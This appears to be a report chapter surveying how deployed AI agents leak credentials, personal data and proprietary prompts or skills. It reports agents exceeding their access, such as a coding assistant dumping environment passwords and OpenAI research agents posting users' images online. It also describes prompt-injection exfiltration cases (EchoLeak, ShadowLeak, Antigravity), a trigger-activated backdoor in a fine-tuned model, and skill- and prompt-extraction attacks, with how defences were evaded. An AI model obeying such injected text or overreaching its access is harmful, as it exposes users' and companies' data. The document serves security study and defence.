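Some of these workflows had defences. Google's workflow marked the outsider's text as untrusted and limited the agent to a short list of commands, but the program still obtained the credential by presenting its request as part of a bug report. In other workflows, only a maintainer could start the agent, but an attacker could hide the instructions from the maintainer, or post harmless text and change it after the maintainer had looked at it. Google has fixed its workflow, and several other vendors have acknowledged the reports or paid bounties.

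How a job stores its credentials can matter as much as which model it uses. *GitInject* (2026) tested the same kind of attack on several agents. One injection obtained a GitHub token from a workflow built on OpenAI's Codex, because an earlier step had saved the token in a file that the agent's sandbox could read. The same text failed against Claude. The Gemini workflow was not exposed to this attack, because a setting kept the token off the disk, but it leaked a different key when the instruction arrived through the project's own instruction file.

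### An attacker with the user's account

In these GitHub attacks a stranger supplied the text. Okta, which sells identity and access management, tested what happens when the attacker has already taken over the account a user gives orders from. According to IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, the team set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model. The agent had full access to a computer, including the store where Apple's system keeps passwords, and took its orders through Telegram.

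The agent could refuse risky actions, so the testers first persuaded it that the user understood the danger. They then had it display an OAuth token in a window on the computer, which they could not see because they could view only the Telegram chat. Next they reset the agent, which removed its record of what it had just done, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent a screenshot that showed the token.

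Most requests for a screenshot are harmless, and after the reset the context contained nothing to suggest that this one wasn't. Any safeguard that relies on the model's judgement has this weakness when an attacker can split a theft into steps and erase the history between them.

The attack assumes that someone already controls the user's Telegram account, which is substantial access because they can tell the agent to read files or send messages. A copied token gives the attacker more, since it can keep working after the user recovers the account, until it expires or someone revokes it. Okta's researchers reported no success rate, and Jeremy Kirk, who directed the work, said that such attacks have to go "long and slow".

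### Leaks without a deceived model

Credentials also leak when nobody has attacked the agent. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* recounts an incident found by a monitoring product from NordLayer, which has an interest in publicising such cases. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to an access token in a configuration file. The same file held production passwords and credentials for the human resources and business intelligence systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service.

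Later, the assistant worked in a fresh copy of the project that didn't have that file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It then recommended replacing the leaked credentials. The assistant had largely followed its instructions. The mistake was to keep a token the task needed in the same file as other things the task didn't need, and to let the assistant read the whole file.

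Whether this counts as a leak depends on the recipient. The passwords reached an AI provider, and TechRadar reports no sign that anyone misused them. A company might accept that risk if a contract forbids the provider from keeping its data, but it would have to trust the provider to comply.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes a test led by HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos. From July to November, his team sent nearly two million prompts containing bait to AI providers to see what happened to the data in them. The bait was unique web addresses and credentials that no legitimate system would use, so any attempt to use one meant that somebody had seen the prompt.

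Unauthorised people obtained data from at least three providers. In the worst case, thieves took a couple of hundred keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, tried some of them within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with them. Resellers on a marketplace for AI services needed only ordinary logging tools to read and keep customers' prompts. Some providers appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings, including those meant to prevent storage. Prompts sent to US-based providers reached Chinese AI organisations, and one of the links the researchers had planted turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

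A couple of hundred keys is just one for roughly every ten thousand of the nearly two million prompts. But the test could detect only people who tried the bait, so it would miss a thief who copied the prompts for their source code and left the keys alone. The providers had also processed the bait alongside real customers' requests, which the thieves almost certainly copied too.

The risk depends heavily on which companies a prompt passes through. A company that pays a large provider directly has fewer intermediaries than one that uses a service which forwards each request to a cheap supplier. Moore warned that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so the first company's promise may offer little protection once the prompt has been forwarded.

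Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million API tokens in early 2026 because its database was missing access rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a first-hand account from a company that sells cloud security, explains that the site's public code contained a key to the database. The database service, Supabase, is designed for websites to publish this kind of key, and uses separate rules to determine which rows a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so anyone with the key could read and write the whole production database. The founder had said that AI wrote all the site's code.

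The tokens belonged to Moltbook accounts. A thief could have used one to post and send messages as somebody's agent, but the token would not have given access to the owner's email or computer. Far fewer people than agents were involved, since about 17,000 owners had registered all 1.5 million agents. Some agents had also shared OpenAI API keys in plain text in private messages, and these were more dangerous than the tokens. Moltbook could replace its own tokens, but only OpenAI or the keys' owners could revoke the OpenAI keys.

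Anyone could also edit the posts, which thousands of agents read. An ordinary database error had therefore made large-scale prompt injection possible, although Wiz changed a post only to prove that it could. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last hole about three hours after Wiz first made contact on the night of January 31, and Wiz deleted the data it had seen. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, so others may have found it too and copied the tokens first.

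## How does an agent give away its users' data?

An attacker who steals a credential still has to use it to get users' records, but an agent already has access to those records and may send them out itself.

How much personal data an attack can expose depends on how the data gets to the agent. The agent starts a task with the conversation so far and any memories the harness saved from earlier ones. It can use its tools to fetch more, such as mail, files and customer records. It also sees some data incidentally while doing a task. For example, when the shop's support agent looks up a double charge, the payments tool may return the customer's home address along with the two payments, although the refund doesn't require the address.

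The shop can delete old memories so that the agent holds less data, and narrow the agent's permissions so that it can fetch less. Neither measure keeps the home address out of the context, because the agent is allowed to look up the payment and the tool returns the address with it. To prevent this, the shop would have to change the tool to return only the fields the task needs. Otherwise the address stays in the context during later steps, when the agent may read something a stranger wrote.

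### A fictitious bank

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) studies the theft of data that an agent sees while doing a task. The experiments use AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent carries out everyday tasks with simulated tools, and some of the tool results contain an attacker's text. AgentDojo's banking section has 11 tools and 16 tasks. AgentDojo already included some data theft attacks, but they targeted only information in content that the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues wrote injections that told the agent to email the attacker personal details it had seen earlier in the task.

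They tried four versions of the request on six models.

| What the injection requested | Result |
|---|---|
| Personal details, but no password | The most effective version, succeeding 93% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% with Llama-4 |
| Only the password | No success with any model except Llama-4 |
| The password and one other detail | Two models released the password, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 18.75% of cases and Llama-4 in 12.5% |
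| The password and two other details | Four of the six models released the password at least once |

The average attack success rate was around 20% for most models and 40% for Llama-4. An attack counted as a success if any of the sensitive data got out, and in many of the successful attacks with mixed requests, the model refused to send the password but sent the rest. Alizadeh and colleagues think that safety training probably made the models wary of sending passwords. The training evidently did much less to protect addresses and account balances, which a fraudster could use to impersonate the customer.

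The finding that models release passwords more readily when asked for other details too rests on few cases. There were 16 tasks, so a leak rate of 18.75% means three leaks and 12.5% means two. GPT-3.5 Turbo released passwords when the injection asked for one extra detail but not when it asked for two, which looks more like chance than a pattern.

The researchers then added 32 tasks, created with the help of language models, and ran all 48 on GPT-4o. The average success rate was about 15%. It was higher for tasks that involved looking up account information or managing a login, and lower for payments. A request to send someone's details presumably stands out less in a task that is already about those details. The attacker didn't need to know much about the victim. On GPT-4o, an injection that correctly named both the user and the model succeeded 16.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for one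 that named neither.

The larger set of tasks also changed the results for defences. On the original 16 tasks, two defences cut the attacks' success rate to zero. One was a classifier that scanned tool results for injections, and the other repeated the user's request after every tool call. On the 48 tasks, no defence reached zero, and repeating the request lost most of its effect. The classifier came close to zero, but it also stopped the agent from completing much of its legitimate work.

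These results are from 2025, on models that their makers have since replaced, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. They may also understate what a determined attacker could have done at the time, because the injections used a few fixed wordings. The *ContextLeak* experiments of 2026 show that newer models still pass private context to outsiders, but those experiments involve a malicious tool that the user has installed, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

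### EchoLeak

The banking agent and its customers were invented, but Microsoft 365 Copilot is a real commercial assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's documents and messages. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

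When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's context. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. A stranger's email could therefore end up in the context next to confidential documents. The researchers wrote a long email covering many routine office topics so that Copilot would retrieve it for a wide range of questions.

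The employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that brought the email up. The email's instructions then led the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the address of an image in its answer. According to *EchoLeak*, Aim Security's FAQ for customers, anything in the context could leak, including the whole chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

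Microsoft had several defences in place, and the attack got past all of them.

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that checked incoming text for injections | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| A browser rule that loaded images only from approved sites | One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch outside addresses on request |
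| References to the sources of an answer | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

When the answer appeared, the browser tried to load the image through the Teams service, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the URL. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, notes that the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

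Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The CVE record, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), dates from June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but only Microsoft counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk to data integrity. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and Microsoft has said the flaw affected no customers.

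Aim Security has given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia, who leads the research team, wrote that the team knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, but the company's answers to customers mention a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside email. If that setting worked, it would have kept the attacker's text out, but it would also have stopped Copilot from answering questions about a client's messages.

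Reddy and Gujral exaggerate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that stole data from a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Greshake and colleagues had compromised Bing's chat two years before, Willison had listed many vulnerable products, and EchoLeak was itself a researchers' demonstration. Aim Security itself makes a narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product that didn't rely on specific user behaviour or restrict which data could leave.

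Reddy and Gujral also recommend that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and include outside email only when the user asks for it. This would have stopped the attack at the start. Repairing the link filter or the Teams service blocks one way for data to get out, but the model remains just as easy to deceive.

ChatGPT's Deep Research feature had a similar flaw when users connected it to Gmail. In the ShadowLeak attack, an attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages, add what it found to a web address, and visit that address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring might show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

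### Agents that recruit other agents

Copilot alone could read the stranger's email, access the confidential files and send data out. If agents can call each other, an attacker can combine these abilities across several agents that each look fairly harmless.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests, called tickets, such as reports of computer problems. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and ask for help with tasks they can't do alone. AppOmni, which sells security for online business software, tested what an attacker could do with this feature. Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. That user filed a ticket with hidden instructions to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to ask other agents for help if necessary.

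An administrator then used an agent whose job was to read and categorise tickets. This agent called a second agent that could read and change records, and the confidential text ended up in the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the agents emailed the contents of records to an outside address and gave the attacker's account an administrator role.

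The attack worked because the agents ran by default with the privileges of the person who started the task, in this case the administrator, even though the instructions came from someone with almost no privileges. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, except that the first agent can call on a more powerful one. A security review that looked at each agent separately could easily miss the attack, because the categorising agent itself had no tool for changing a record.

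Costello reported the behaviour to ServiceNow, which, according to AppOmni, confirmed that it was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the software was working as designed, and told The Hacker News (2025) that this made the discovery alarming. The attack works only if the relevant tools run without approval. Customers can require a person's approval before an agent changes a record or sends an email, and can also put agents into separate teams.

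ServiceNow can therefore reasonably say that customers control the risk. But the settings that let agents recruit each other were on by default, and AppOmni found that administrators often didn't realise the software had grouped their agents into a team. AppOmni has an interest in making this look serious, because in November 2025 it launched a product to detect such attacks. AppOmni reported no success rate, so its test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works.

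### A fault inside the model

All these attacks use text to manipulate a model that hasn't been tampered with. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) introduces Back-Reveal, an attack in which the attacker trains the model itself to steal data, and so doesn't need to plant anything in the user's email or files.

The attacker takes an open model, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) for a speciality, such as helping people who stream video. The model usually works as advertised, but the attacker has also trained it to respond to a trigger, a combination of ordinary words from that field. A streamer might use the trigger just by asking how to connect two common programs.

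The model then calls the tool that searches its memory of the user for details such as name, location and contact information. Next it makes what looks like a web search but is a request to the attacker's server, with those details encoded in the address. Finally, it answers the question. Zhang and Pei used 2,500 training examples of this sequence for each trigger and mixed in ordinary examples so that the model would behave normally at other times.

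The theft can continue over several turns. The server compares what it has received with a list of what the attacker wants, then returns a search result that looks relevant but is designed to draw out the rest. If the server doesn't have the user's location, for instance, the result might mention that connection speeds vary by region, which prompts the model to ask where the user lives. The result can also contain the trigger words, so that the model repeats them and activates the fault again on the next turn.

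A filter that scans incoming text for injected instructions cannot detect the start of the theft, because the harmful behaviour is in the model's weights. The later search results contain no explicit instructions either, because Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to word them as statements of fact. The lethal trifecta can mislead a designer in this case, because the untrusted part of the system is the model rather than something it reads.

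The attack works only if someone installs a stranger's model, connects it to a store of personal data and lets it send requests to any address. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that services with a strict list of permitted connections are less exposed, but they argue that many people who run open models on their own machines have no such list.

### A leak without an attacker

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had posted users' images on image-hosting sites. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as having identified "53 instances to date". The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users, some of whom may have uploaded several. The article calls the leak OpenAI's first known security incident to affect user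 data.

An agent can give away user data while carrying out a task, without a hacker being involved. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that agents in OpenAI's research environment sent some of the images people had uploaded to ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI had kept the images for training and evaluating its models. The agents created unlisted links, which don't appear in a site's public listings but usually work for anyone who has the address. Most of the images are now offline. OpenAI has not disclosed what they showed or when the agents posted them.

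The users had given the images to a chatbot, and many probably never imagined that a research agent with internet access would handle them. The Brussels Times reports that they had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Gulf News describes a setting that lets consumers opt out, and someone who never looked for it might not feel they had agreed. Consent to training does not cover publication, and OpenAI itself called this an inappropriate use of the data.

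OpenAI says that it removes names, contact details and metadata before it uses such material. But sources told Reuters that this process may not always remove everything that identifies a person, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI has a rogue AI problem*. A photograph of someone's face can identify them even without their name.

### What the law requires after a leak

A company that deploys an agent is responsible for the personal data the agent handles, even if a stranger deceived the model. In the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a processor. In the support example, the shop is the controller, and a firm that hosts the agent for the shop would normally be a processor.

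The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental disclosure as well as theft, so an agent that emails a customer's file to the wrong person can cause one without any attacker. The controller then has these duties under Articles 33 and 34:

- It must notify the data protection authority without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk.
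- It must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the risk to them is high. It can make a public announcement instead if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort.
- It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. If an injection led the support agent to email 200 customers' names, addresses and orders to a stranger, the shop would almost certainly have to notify the authority. It would probably have to tell the customers too if the email included details a fraudster could use.

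If EchoLeak exposed nobody's data, it was a vulnerability but not a breach, and Copilot's customers had nothing to report. But a company can only conclude that no data was exposed if somebody has records of what the agent read and sent. In a case like ShadowLeak, where the data leaves from the provider's servers, the company would depend on the provider for those records.

The GDPR also imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Controllers must limit personal data to what the purpose needs, build protection into a system's design and assess the risks of high-risk uses in advance. A payments tool that returns a home address for every refund fits badly with the first duty. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the EU, discusses this duty in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). It has also discussed agents with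 several such companies, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026).

Fines for the most serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission investigates X over ‘nudification’ of images via Grok* (2026), which covers a different kind of AI case. The maximum for failing to report a breach is half that, €10 million or 2%.

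Anonymisation makes notification harder. The GDPR does not cover data that can no longer identify anyone, so it would not apply to OpenAI's images if they were fully anonymised. If some still showed recognisable people, the GDPR could apply, but OpenAI says it cannot link the images to the users who uploaded them and so could not notify those users. They cannot tell from a public announcement whether their own pictures were among the 53.

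## What intellectual property can be extracted from an agent?

If the support agent leaks the shop's routine for settling disputed charges, the victim is the shop rather than a customer, as it would be with a leaked home address. The thief may be a customer, since a competitor can open an account, pay the normal price and ask questions. The agent's replies may then reveal what the competitor wants, and the shop can't cut off those replies without shutting down the service.

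A company may regard several parts of an agent as its own, and they differ in how much it would cost someone else to replace them.

| Asset | What it contains | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions, sometimes with worked examples | Easy for a general assistant, harder if experts wrote and tested the examples |
| Tool definitions | The names, descriptions and arguments of the tools | Easy, though they show an attacker what the agent can reach |
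| Skills | Procedures, with any scripts, templates and data | Hard if the rules and figures came from long experience |
| Arrangement of agents | How many there are, what each does and which passes work to which | The layout is easy to copy, but each agent's instructions take longer to write |
| Source code and documents | The material the agent works on | Usually hardest, since it may be the company's main product |

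Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, argue that the written workflow is the most valuable part of a skill, because the scripts are easier to replace than the author's expertise. Most skills probably aren't worth much, however. The same paper cites a marketplace that reported over 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in total earnings for creators, or roughly $50 a listing. The valuable skills are more likely to be those a company keeps on its own servers while charging customers for the results. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, name law, medical coding and security operations as fields where companies already sell access this way.

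### Asking for the skill

The simplest way to get a skill is to ask the agent for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues installed ten popular public skills in the coding agent OpenCode and tried to obtain the complete instruction file of one of them. A language model wrote ten basic requests, and the researchers made twelve versions of each, making 120 prompts. Some versions added a cover story, such as a claim to be an administrator, and some added examples or encouraged the model to reason step by step. The researchers sent each prompt up to three times and kept the best result.

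Plain requests obtained an exact copy of the file an average of 48% of the time across five models. The rate ranged from none of ten requests with DeepSeek-V3.2 to nine of ten with GPT-5. Encouraging step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 72%. Counting only exact copies understates the loss. Another model, acting as a judge, estimated that DeepSeek's replies to the plain requests still revealed 69% of the content. The attack also worked on the ChatGPT and Claude websites.

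The agents in these tests had no added instructions to keep the file confidential, and the file was public anyway. The researchers therefore also tested three defences.

| Defence | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| A model that screens requests | It blocked all 120 attack prompts and none of 120 harmless ones | Nobody rewrote the prompts to get past it |
| Detailed confidentiality instructions placed in the skill | No exact copies got out | Models still gave away much of the content in other words |
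| A filter that compares replies with the skill, by wording and by meaning | No exact copies got out, and it blocked no harmless replies | Translated and reworded copies got through |

Wang and colleagues blame the filter's failure on thresholds that were too lenient, but that doesn't seem to explain it. By their stated rule, the filter should have blocked any reply that the judge scored at 0.60 or more, and the translated and reworded copies scored at least 0.85 on average. A defence of this kind has to work every time, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one good copy.

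In *SEEK*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked 40 skills that companies and research groups had built into their own scientific research platforms. All eight platforms leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every skill tested after a single direct request. Biomni leaked none in response to single requests, but it leaked all six of its skills when the attacker could adjust its approach over up to 20 rounds.

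SEEK is an attacking agent that keeps notes on what each reply reveals and uses them to plan the next request. It succeeded every time on 12 skills from two platforms, and it needed fewer rounds than the simpler adaptive attack (2.5 versus 3.7 on one platform, 3.5 versus 5.7 on the other). The researchers also added a confidentiality rule to the project instructions of a third platform. The rule stopped all the simpler attacks on six skills, but SEEK still obtained one of the six skills in the eleventh round by using partial answers to ask for increasingly exact details.

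The 40 skills were probably not all secret. Gui and colleagues mention that Biomni and another platform, SciencePal, let users read the original skill texts through a separate skill-management interface and show whole skill files on screen while the agent works, so their customers hardly need an attack to get them. On a third platform, ClawBio, the researchers found a stricter mode that leaked nothing to the simpler attacks. This mode gives the model short descriptions of what each skill does, and ordinary software runs the skill, so the model has no skill file to repeat.

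### Mapping a team of agents

Some products divide the work among several agents. The shop might have one agent that classifies a ticket, a second that investigates it and a third that writes the reply. A customer's text goes only to the first agent, and the customer sees only what the third one writes, so a request for the second agent's instructions would normally fail.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an attack called MASLEAK to get around this. It works like a computer worm. The attacker's text leads each agent to add its own details to a record, then pass on both the record and the text to the next agent. The attack has to succeed at three points:

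P(success) = P(the text reaches the agent) × P(the agent discloses its details) × P(the details survive to the final reply).

If each probability were 0.9, the attack would succeed about 73% of the time. Earlier attacks focused on disclosure and did badly against teams of agents.

The researchers generated 810 artificial systems for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. They scored the attack by averaging seven measures of how well it recovered the system prompts, task instructions, tools, number of agents and connections between them. The average ranged from 0.70 with GPT-4o-mini to 0.82 with GPT-4o, while none of the earlier attacks exceeded 0.10. The attack typically took fewer than ten queries. Adding warnings or reminders to the agents' prompts, or marking where the user's text began and ended, made little difference.

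They also tested the attack on Coze, a commercial platform for building and hosting agents, where the average score was 81.4%. Coze hides how its applications work, so the researchers could not have verified what they extracted from a stranger's application. They recruited PhD students to build ten applications and attacked those. Scores ranged from 47% for a tool that logs medical symptoms to 100% for one that manages financial goals.

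The 81.4% is an average of similarity scores, not the share of applications that the attack copied completely. The scores are highest for the parts easiest to rebuild. On Coze, the attack almost always found the right number of agents and the connections between them, but it recovered the exact wording of only 62% of system prompts. All the models in the main tests date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

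### Rebuilding a skill from its answers

An attacker can also copy what a skill does without ever seeing its text. *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (Hua, Xu and Li, 2026) describes an attack that uses only requests the service is meant to answer. The attacker reads the skill's public description, guesses what kind of rules the skill contains, and submits tasks that would give different results under different rules. A language model then writes a program that reproduces the answers. Wherever the program's answer to a new task differs from the service's, the attacker investigates further and corrects the program.

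In one worked example, a hidden skill sorts documents by priority. It marks a 500-word budget review as normal and the same review with 501 words as needing attention, so the attacker has found a length limit. It marks a 600-word report on another subject as normal, which shows that length alone isn't enough for a document to be marked as needing attention.

Hua and colleagues attacked 30 skills, using at most 82 queries for each, and measured success as the share of new inputs that the copy answered correctly. The median was 87% for skills that combine several rules, 83% for thresholds, 82% for lookup tables, 77% for procedures and 43% for numerical formulas. In one failure, 24 queries revealed too little of a codebook with 230 entries. In another, the attacking model used a well-known formula for comparing weightlifters when the skill contained a different one.

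They also report that the attack recovered 18 of 21 skills taken from public collections "above floor" on the strongest model they attacked. This is a low bar, since the floor is the score of a trivial program, such as one that always gives the most common answer. All 30 skills also had definite answers, because the researchers needed them to score the copies. A skill for writing good legal letters would be harder to copy this way and harder to test.

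A filter that checks each reply for text copied from the protected file can't stop this attack, because a reply containing only "priority 2" has almost no words in common with the file. The attacker learns the secret from the pattern across many replies, each of which is what the customer paid for. When Hua and colleagues ran such a filter on 252 ordinary queries from their attack, it blocked none of the replies. A separate detector for suspicious requests flagged 17 of the queries (6.7%), though it caught all four requests that openly asked for the skill's text.

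Tsai and colleagues went further and rebuilt whole skills, including their supporting files, in a form installable on another agent. Their attack, Daydreaming, also chooses tasks whose results would differ depending on which guess is correct. It first tests individual rules, then compares plans for the complete skill, and finally works out the details of each file. They attacked seven skills on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, using about 32 queries per skill, with defences against disclosure on throughout.

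They then gave the copies to a different model and tested it on five new tasks. Each task included a series of partial checks, and the researchers calculated

recovery = (score with the copy − score with no skill) ÷ (score with the original − score with no skill).

Copies made from Kimi K3 scored 0.806, compared with 0.566 for no skill and 0.843 for the original, so they recovered about 87% of the original skill's improvement. The paper's abstract gives this figure as its main result, but it is the highest of the three. Copies made from Claude Opus 5 recovered 72%, and those from GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. When the researchers counted only fully completed tasks, recovery fell to 73% for Kimi K3, 27% for Claude Opus 5 and 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

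The results for single tasks are even less impressive. The original skills mattered most in a task about detecting network intrusions, which the model always completed with them and never without them. It never completed the task with any of the copies. In two other tasks, some copies did better than the originals, which suggests that chance affected the averages. In the experiment on defences, a new set of copies made from Claude Opus 5 scored 0.395 on the partial checks, compared with 0.764 in the main experiment. Tsai and colleagues warn against comparing separate runs, but a thief's results would also vary from run to run.

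Both studies show that copying from behaviour is possible and cheap, but not that the copy is reliably as good as the original. Providers can make copying harder by limiting queries, giving less precise answers, or watching for customers whose questions systematically explore a rule. These measures also affect honest customers, who may have good reasons to submit many similar tasks.

### Source code in a coding agent

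A coding agent works on source code, which may be a company's most valuable property, and the thief is usually a stranger rather than a customer. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, published by the security company PromptArmor in November 2025, demonstrates such a theft from Antigravity, Google's code editor with built-in agents. A user asked the agent to follow an online guide for adding a feature, and the guide contained instructions in type too small for a person to notice. These instructions made the agent collect credentials and excerpts of the user's code, put them into a web address and open that address in Antigravity's browser.

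Two safeguards failed. A setting prevented the agent from opening the file that held the credentials, but the agent read it with a terminal command. The browser had a list of permitted sites, but by default the list included a public service that lets anyone record the requests they receive. A web address can carry only a limited amount of text, so this method suits keys and short excerpts better than a whole codebase, though one of those keys might give access to the rest of the company's code.

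### Are prompts trade secrets?

Developers can respond to these attacks by assuming that anything in a prompt will become public. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises them not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Experiments that test how well models avoid revealing secrets planted in their system prompts are covered below with the other prompt-level defences.

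Some companies, by contrast, claim their prompts as trade secrets. To qualify under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also be valuable because others don't know it and can't readily ascertain it by proper means. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, recent decisions applying Massachusetts law have relied heavily on whether the owner imposed real contractual and technical limits on access.

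The best-known case so far ended without settling the question. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court. OpenEvidence (2025) alleges in its complaint that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie repeatedly tried to make the service reveal its full system prompt. It also accuses Pathway of posing as a medical provider in Florida to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had obtained nothing, that the prompt was still confidential and that it had only done normal competitive benchmarking, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*.

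OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). In that case, OpenEvidence accuses Doximity's executives of impersonating doctors and trying to extract its prompt.

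The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model gives out freely can still be a trade secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that companies have answered by comparing prompts to the source code of ordinary software, which can remain a trade secret after the finished program goes on sale. The comparison is imperfect because customers who buy a program normally get a version that people can't easily read, whereas a model may repeat its prompt in plain English to anyone who asks.

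How the attacker got the information also matters. The Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means, so a false claim to be a doctor could help OpenEvidence's case. It does not treat reverse engineering as improper, so a customer who works out a skill's rules from honestly purchased answers might have a good defence. The provider might then have to rely on its contract. Tsai and colleagues note that vendors' terms already forbid customers from reverse-engineering the service or using its answers to build a competitor.

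Even developers who assume that a prompt will leak have a legal reason to protect it. A confidentiality rule that an attacker eventually defeats may still count as evidence that the company took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret. A company that shows its skill files to every user would find it much harder to argue that they were secret.

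## How often are deployed agents attacked?

Researchers carried out most of the thefts described so far, often against their own accounts or test systems. Their work shows what an attacker could do to an agent, but not how often attackers do it. There are four grades of evidence on how often attacks happen, and people who disagree about the threat are often relying on different grades.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
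|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | The attack works on the system the researchers set up | That it would get past a commercial product's defences, or that anyone has tried |
| Flaw shown in a live product | A product that people use would have given up data | That a criminal found the flaw too |
| Hostile text found in the wild | Somebody wants to manipulate agents | That an agent read the text and obeyed it |
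| Confirmed theft | An attacker succeeded at least once | How many others did |

*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a typical laboratory demonstration by Gibney for Forcepoint, which sells data security. He set his criteria for success in advance, which makes the result more credible, but he tested only one unprotected email summariser. EchoLeak and Comment and Control are stronger evidence because they involved products that were in use.

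### Hostile text on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each monthly snapshot contains two to three billion pages, mostly from static sites such as blogs and forums. The archive skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, which excludes most social media. Google first searched for well-known injection phrases. Most of the pages this finds are articles about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and finally had people check the results.

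Most of the remaining text fell into six categories:

- pranks, such as hidden text that tells an assistant to change its tone;
- guidance from site owners who want summaries of their pages to include some context;
- promotion, which tries to make assistants recommend a business, and some of which seemed to come from automated marketing software;
- deterrents, including one that sends agents to a page that never finishes loading;
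- attempts to steal data, which were few and crude, and one of which was plainly a site author's experiment;
- attempts at destruction, with commands to delete the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

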